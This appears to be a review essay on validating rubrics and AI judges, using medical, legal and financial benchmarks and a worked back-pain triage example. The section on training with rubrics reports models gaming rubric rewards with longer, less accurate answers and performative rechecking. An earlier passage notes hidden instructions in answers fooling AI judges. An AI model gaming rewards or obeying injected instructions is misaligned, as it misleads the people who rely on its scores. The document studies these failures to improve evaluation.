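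Judges came closest to people on task quality, the only rating based on requirements that a reviewer could check. This supports the claim that reviewers agree more about checkable things, although the evidence comes from a single rubric. In another part of the study, on health advice, judges comparing pairs of answers had a kappa of 0.445 with each other and only 0.128 with people. That gap is harder to interpret because the data combine 15 people's ratings without identifying who gave which, so it's impossible to tell how well those people agreed with each other.

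### Predicting a verdict without reading the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined another possible source of agreement, the wording of the rubric. They trained a program to predict a judge's HealthBench verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. It did better than chance, scoring above 0.5 and in some cases above 0.8 on standard measures. They found a similar pattern with rubrics for research questions.

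This could have an innocent explanation, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. If nearly every answer advises the user to see a doctor, anyone could predict the verdict on a criterion that requires this advice. Physicians' verdicts also depend on the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences among the 34 criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts.

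To test whether the judge's verdicts depended on the answers, Bagaria and colleagues had a model write two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to fail it. The judge gave the two answers different verdicts in only 37.7% of pairs. When they reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Such a judge could be very consistent with itself because its verdicts depend too little on what it is judging.

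The study used one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, so these rates may not apply to the larger models in the other studies. Another small model wrote the paired answers and reversed the criteria. The researchers checked its work, but if some answers meant to fail a criterion actually met it, the judge was right to keep its verdict in those cases.

### Dropping criteria instead of rewriting them

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the SummEval result. It dropped the criteria on which judges often disagreed, and the remaining verdicts were closer to human ones. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743.

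Their method needs no human labels. It scores each criterion as (1 + a) ÷ (2 + n), where n is the number of outputs and a is the number on which all the judges agreed. At the strictest setting, it kept criteria that scored at least 0.80. With 10 outputs, it would keep a criterion if the judges agreed on 9 (10 ÷ 12, or 0.83) but drop it if they agreed on 8 (9 ÷ 12, or 0.75).

The two results are compatible because the studies changed different things. Han and Kim reworded the disputed criteria, while Chen and colleagues removed them, which can raise average agreement with people without changing any verdict. Suppose that judges match people on 95% of verdicts for 60 clear criteria and 65% for 40 disputed ones, or 83% overall. If a designer drops the disputed criteria, the figure rises to 95%, although the judges are no better.

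Disagreement among judges can still show which criteria they apply badly. In the Indian study, the judges agreed most about task quality, both with each other and with people. Dropping criteria on which judges disagree could therefore remove a lot of error. But on JudgmentBench, the correlation between how well judges agreed on a criterion and how well they matched the human labels was only 0.127. The judges also marked criteria as met 56 to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people. Filtering by agreement did not fully remove this mismatch, because judges who share a lenient standard agree with one another.

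The paper doesn't report how many criteria survived on JudgmentBench. On two sets of financial tasks, the strictest setting kept fewer than half of the criteria (286 of 624 and 81 of 195). Agreement with the labels rose to 0.97 on both sets, but those labels came from a language model, not people. At one point, the paper describes JudgmentBench's reviewers as a panel of people and language models. If the human labels used to measure success had also helped choose the criteria, the improvement would be partly circular, although the authors say the filter used only agreement between judges.

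Whatever caused the improvement, this is direct evidence that designers selected items by agreement, and such evidence was hard to find in medicine. An earlier financial benchmark was stricter, requiring three judges to agree about every one of ten systems, and only 26% of the criteria passed. Chen and colleagues calculate that an error rate of about 4.5% per judge would be enough to produce that pass rate, so the rule discards good criteria along with bad ones. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) also advise leaving out subjective or complex criteria that a simple judge can't grade reliably.

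The earlier example of two unreliable items showed that dropping a vague criterion can improve a score, while dropping one about judgment makes it worse. To tell which happened on JudgmentBench, researchers would need experts' overall verdicts on the same legal work. They could then check whether the shorter rubric's scores predicted those verdicts better than the full rubric's did.

### Is agreement with experts evidence of validity?

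Agreement with experts is better evidence of an AI judge's validity than agreement among judges, because experts are less likely to share the judges' mistakes. If a judge's errors are unrelated to an expert's, the correlation between their scores is the product of each one's correlation with quality. So if their scores correlate at 0.42 and the expert's scores correlate with quality at 0.7, the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.42 ÷ 0.7, or 0.6. But if both give extra credit for confident writing, part of the 0.42 comes from that shared bias, and the judge's correlation with quality is below 0.6.

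Researchers also have to decide what to do when the experts disagree. Han and Kim compared their HealthBench judges with the physicians' majority view and excluded ties. About 145 of the 799 cases were dropped, mostly because of ties, so the results show little about how judges handle cases that divide physicians. Including ties would have raised a different problem, because a judge can't agree with both sides.

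An expert and a judge may also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared language models with clinicians who had assessed whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases and raised entirely different concerns in 30.2%. A study that recorded only the verdicts would have counted all of these cases as agreement.

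The experts' criteria may be wrong too. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test based on clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted their criteria without any formal link to medical evidence. If a physician gives 8 points to outdated advice, a judge that applies the criterion perfectly will reward answers containing that advice. *Rubricon* treats expert-written rubrics as the gold standard and assesses automatically generated ones by how similarly they rank answers. The same AI judge applies both rubrics, so any bias it has toward certain answers could make the rankings more similar.

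Some tests don't depend on expert opinion. Researchers can put a known error into an answer and check whether the judge and the experts find it. The studies with standardized patients were similar, because they used cases with a known correct diagnosis. The pitch for a banned tutoring business also worked this way, because the business was banned no matter how highly the judges rated the writing.

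## Do rubrics for AI decisions score the decision or the written account of it?

When an AI system decides whether to refer a patient or approve a loan, a reviewer can read its transcript, which records what the system read, did and wrote. Like a patient's chart, a transcript is partly the decision-maker's own account. A reviewer using a rubric may therefore give a wrong decision a high score because the system explained it well.

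### Charts and transcripts

| | Doctor and chart | AI system and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The doctor examines, advises and prescribes | The system opens records, weighs the facts and books an appointment |
| What the record contains | What the doctor had time to write down | A log of the system's actions and its own explanation |
| What a typical criterion requires | A prescription, or a documented reason for not giving one | A mention of a risk, or a stated reason for the decision |
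| What the reviewer sees | The chart | Sometimes the whole transcript, sometimes only the final answer |

Medical charts and AI records differ most in how complete they are. The charts in the first American study omitted 30% of what happened, whereas software can log every action automatically. But writing takes an AI system almost no effort, so its explanation can mention every consideration, including those that had no effect on the decision. Suppose a system takes into account only half of the considerations that a good decision depends on. If its explanation mentions 95% of those and 80% of the others, a checklist of mentions gives it (0.5 × 0.95) + (0.5 × 0.80), or about 88%. Explanations like this would make an AI system's decisions look better than they were, while the charts made doctors' care look worse.

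A complete log doesn't solve this, because it can show that the system opened the kidney results before recommending a drug, but not that the results affected the recommendation.

The written account can even influence the reviewer directly. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time against AI judges that used rubrics. A technician reviewing a chart would presumably ignore a note telling her to pass the case.

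### A poor decision with a good explanation

Suppose a clinic uses AI to sort patients' messages. A 58-year-old man writes that his back pain has been getting worse for a week, and that since yesterday he has had trouble passing urine and numbness between his legs. Something may be pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine. Delay can cause permanent damage, so he needs to go to hospital the same day.

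System A writes a page that summarises the patient's symptoms, discusses muscle strain and a slipped disc, explains why strain is more likely, and lists warning signs that need urgent care. It then books physiotherapy for two weeks later. System B writes, "Possible nerve compression. Go to the emergency department now."

| Criterion | Points | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the symptoms and how long they have lasted | 4 | 4 | 0 |
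| Considers at least two possible causes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gives a reason for the decision | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sends him to hospital the same day | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 22 | 16 (73%) | 10 (45%) |

An expert would fail System A and pass System B, perhaps with a complaint about the short note. Two technicians using the rubric would agree with each other and prefer System A. For System B to win, the designer would have to make the last criterion worth more than 12 points, or about 43% of the total, or give zero to any answer that fails it.

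At least this rubric includes the right decision, because its author wrote it for this patient. A general rubric for all messages could not specify what to decide in each case. Medical reviewers rarely had criteria for a single case, but such criteria are practical for AI developers when they reuse the same test cases many times. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance, the experts who set the tasks also supplied reference answers. A language model drafted criteria for each task, and experts rewrote them and gave each a weight from 1 to 10.

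Even so, the decision itself can carry little weight. The tasks have 17 criteria on average. If the decision carried the maximum 10 points and the other 16 criteria averaged 5 points each, it would make up only 11% of the score. The designers also kept only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excluded those that relied on subjective preference. This makes grading easier, but it could exclude decisions on which good professionals disagree.

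### Rubrics written by language models

Experts are expensive, so developers often have a language model write the whole rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that model-written rubrics favour surface features such as format and length, and neglect unstated requirements, such as whether a task is possible.

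*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers with people's verdicts on which is better. Seven AI judges chose the better answer in 47 to 60% of pairs when they wrote their own rubrics, and in 73 to 85% when they used rubrics written by people.

In one example, a user asks how much savings of 120,000 will grow to over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked. In another, a user wants code that converts every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The model-written rubric penalised an answer that said so and offered to handle some of the queries. Both model-written rubrics were written as if the system should do as it was told, though whether to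 do so was the decision most worth checking.

The survey's claim about format and length goes beyond what Zhang and colleagues measured. Depending on the method, 54 to 76% of the criteria that models wrote matched nothing in the human rubric. In a separate analysis, 13.7% of model-written criteria were strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of human ones. Neither figure measures how many criteria were about format or length. Those features mattered mainly in how the researchers chose answers to compare. To find pairs that would mislead judges, they looked for ones in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so human rubrics may help less in ordinary use.

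Judges using human-written rubrics could still be swayed by a good explanation. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that an answer didn't provide it, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

### Classifying the faults

RIFT (Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a classification of the ways rubrics fail. The table lists its eight faults, with definitions from *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) and invented examples for the man with back pain.

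| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses a vague term without explaining it | "Is suitably cautious" |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one item | "Names a cause and arranges follow-up" |
| Ungrounded | Requires a fact-check but gives nothing to check against | "Follows current guidelines" |
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing, or is too narrow | "Discusses muscle strain" |
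| Missing criteria | Omits something the task clearly requires | No item about going to hospital |
| Hackable | Allows a high score without a better answer | A point for every warning sign listed |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad answers similar scores | "Mentions back pain" |
| Redundant | Scores the same thing twice | "Gives a reason" and "explains why" |

Donabedian worried mainly that lists of explicit criteria would be incomplete. System A benefits from a different problem, since the rubric includes the right criterion but gives it too little weight.

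Dixit and Hosseini used five language models to look for these faults in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. A majority of the models flagged 56% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, and flagged the rubrics for 89% of the conversations as missing a necessary criterion. The models agreed closely on whether answers met the criteria, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88, but much less on which criteria were faulty, with kappas of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the fault.

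The high fault rates may be exaggerated. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, revised RIFT and tested whether a model could diagnose rubrics they had deliberately damaged. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and labelled far too many rubrics misaligned. The models in the HealthBench study may have overreported faults as much, and no physicians checked their findings.

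The revision adds badly chosen weights to the list of faults. To look for them, Aich and colleagues had a language model play five experts and decide which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by people, the more essential criteria tended to carry less weight. On average, an answer that failed only the essential criterion with the least weight would still keep 95% of its score. System A kept 73% despite a dangerous decision. But the experts were simulated, so the model may have misjudged some criteria whose weights were right.

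A faulty rubric can still rank systems correctly. When Dixit and Hosseini split combined criteria into separate items, scores changed by up to 15.9 points in the affected conversations, but the six models they compared stayed in the same order. The stable ranking is more reassuring for a clinic choosing between systems than for a patient whose referral depends on one decision.

### Rubrics compared with overall preferences

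Researchers in the study described earlier dropped disputed criteria from JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks that also includes lawyers' overall preferences between answers. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 30 legal tasks, varying its instructions to produce three levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers each scored answers to some tasks against an expert's rubric and, for other tasks, chose the better of two answers. The answer meant to be better scored higher on the rubric in 54.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and lawyers choosing directly preferred it in 66.9%.

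After the researchers pooled the judgments on each task, the average correlation with the intended order was 0.150 for rubrics and 0.908 for preferences. Pooling makes the difference look larger. For each task, lawyers made about 17 comparisons between each pair of quality levels. If each comparison is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time.

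The lawyers may also have been responding to length. The better answer was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. When the researchers had the model rewrite weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, lawyers preferred the excellent answers 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. Yang and colleagues estimate that lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57% of the time if neither were longer. That is only slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics, though the figures come from different sets of pairs and length may have raised the rubric scores too. Longer answers may also have contained better analysis, so part of the lawyers' preference could be justified.

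The study changed two things at once, because the lawyers without a rubric also had a second answer to compare. A fairer test of explicit criteria would also have those lawyers give single answers an overall score. *SoK* adds that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers, and that the better answers were better in every respect. Real answers often differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting that.

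Explicit criteria did not produce especially high agreement here either. When more than one lawyer used the rubric to score the same answer, reliability was 0.442, about half the 0.88 that English doctors reached with explicit criteria.

These lawyers judged written legal work, not an AI system's decisions. Applying the results to referrals or loans is therefore an inference, and so is the broader parallel with chart review.

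### Stated reasons and actual causes

System B gave suspected nerve compression as its reason for sending the man to hospital. To test whether his numbness and trouble passing urine determined that decision, researchers can remove these symptoms from the message and run the system again. They need to run both versions many times because a system's answers can vary between runs. If it sends him to hospital in 96 of 100 runs with the symptoms but in only 10 of 100 without them, the symptoms strongly affected the decision. If it sends him in 95 of 100 runs without them, they made little difference, and the stated reason was misleading.

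Removing only one symptom could mislead researchers. Trouble passing urine might be enough on its own to justify the hospital visit, so a good system could make the same decision without the numbness. Researchers therefore need to remove the symptoms both separately and together. They can also change facts that shouldn't matter, such as the man's name, to see whether the decision changes.

Reading the explanation is no substitute for this. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judged each step of 1,000 solutions a model had written to maths problems. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong. The model may have corrected some of those mistakes later, or reached the answer in a way that the written steps don't show. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. A rubric that gives points for each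 correct step would therefore give many wrong answers a good deal of credit, just as it would reward System A's page of sensible observations.

The researchers call a solution faithful if its answer and all its steps are correct. But even correct steps might not have produced the answer, so this measure can't replace rerunning the problem with changed facts.

### Training a model to score well

Developers also use rubrics to train models. The model writes several answers, an AI judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the rubric gives points for mentioning risks, the model can learn to mention them whether or not they affect its decisions.

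*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts 12,956 criteria into those that reward an answer for containing something and those that penalise faults, such as errors. During training, the model's answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, and from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims, and judges working without the rubric rated their quality lower. The study doesn't show that the imbalance in the criteria caused the decline.

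*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar problem with medical questions. After training, answers covered more of the relevant points but were less appropriate than the untrained model's answers when judged by physicians' criteria that the training had not used. The researchers attribute this to adding up points, which lets a model make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. When they kept the criteria but required groups of them to be met together, answers became more appropriate without covering less. System A would lose its advantage under such a rule if the decision were grouped with the points for explaining it.

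The length of training also matters. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that models trained on initial rubrics improved at first and then got worse, and that repeatedly refining the rubrics with examples of excellent answers delayed the decline. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reported a similar rise and fall on tasks unlike those used in training.

But other studies found that training on rubrics produced real improvements. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models trained this way also improved on a multiple-choice science test, where a persuasive explanation can't raise the score. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the gains remained when judges from other model families scored the answers without seeing the rubric. These judges had a correct answer for reference, so writing alone was less likely to raise the score. Training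 doesn't always make answers longer, either. In *Autorubric*, it raised the average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became 33% shorter. A check with a different judge was inconclusive, so it's unclear how much of that small gain was specific to the judge used in training.

A method that helps on one task can cause trouble on another. When Xie and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, it learned to keep rewriting and rechecking its work, because the rubric rewarded visible checking. The model did this in 48.1% of its attempts at problems from a 2025 American competition, often without finishing. Scoring each step separately, and keeping the reward for the right answer apart from the rubric score, reduced the rate to 26.5%.

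### How to test a rubric for decisions

A valid rubric should give higher scores to better decision-makers. Researchers can test this by comparing systems of known skill, or by making one system worse on purpose, for example by hiding part of the patient's record. Medical examiners did something similar when they compared students with experienced doctors. But JudgmentBench shows the difficulty, because its better answers were also longer. To separate the decision from the account, researchers could write up good and poor decisions both fully and briefly. For the man with back pain, the rubric would give these scores:

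| | Full account | Short account |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 100% | 45% |
| Wrong decision | 73% | 18% |

Under this rubric, making the right decision adds 27 points and writing a full account adds 55, about twice as much. Researchers could run the same test on any rubric without asking experts to grade anything, as long as they know which decision is right.

They can also alter the facts so that the right decision changes. Suppose a second version of the message leaves out the numbness and trouble passing urine, so the man has ordinary back pain and physiotherapy is reasonable. A system that sends everyone to hospital would be right about the first version and wrong about the second. If its score doesn't fall, the rubric has the same weakness as the four-hour antibiotic rule and isn't testing whether the system can tell the two patients apart.

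Altered cases serve the same purpose as standardized patients but are much cheaper. A system also doesn't remember the earlier version of a case unless someone has given it access to that version. But if the system asks the man a question, someone has to write his reply or have another model play him, and different replies could lead to different decisions. Researchers must also keep the records and software the same between runs, or they won't know what changed the decision.

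Some decisions can also be checked against their outcomes. A bank can see whether borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants its system refused would have. Rubric scores can fail to predict outcomes even when reviewers agree. Chen, Han and colleagues describe research that compared rubric scores with business conversion rates, such as the share of customers who buy something. Some parts of the rubric predicted these rates well, while others had almost no correlation with them.

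For difficult cases, researchers still need experts, but they can limit what the experts see. The experts would first read the facts the system had and the decision it made, but not its explanation, the system's name or the patient's outcome. That would stop them from rewarding good writing or judging with hindsight. After recording their verdicts, they could read the explanation and say whether it changed their minds. It might include a fact they had missed, such as a bad drug reaction in last year's notes, which they could check in the record. If they change their minds without finding such a fact, they may be responding to the writing.
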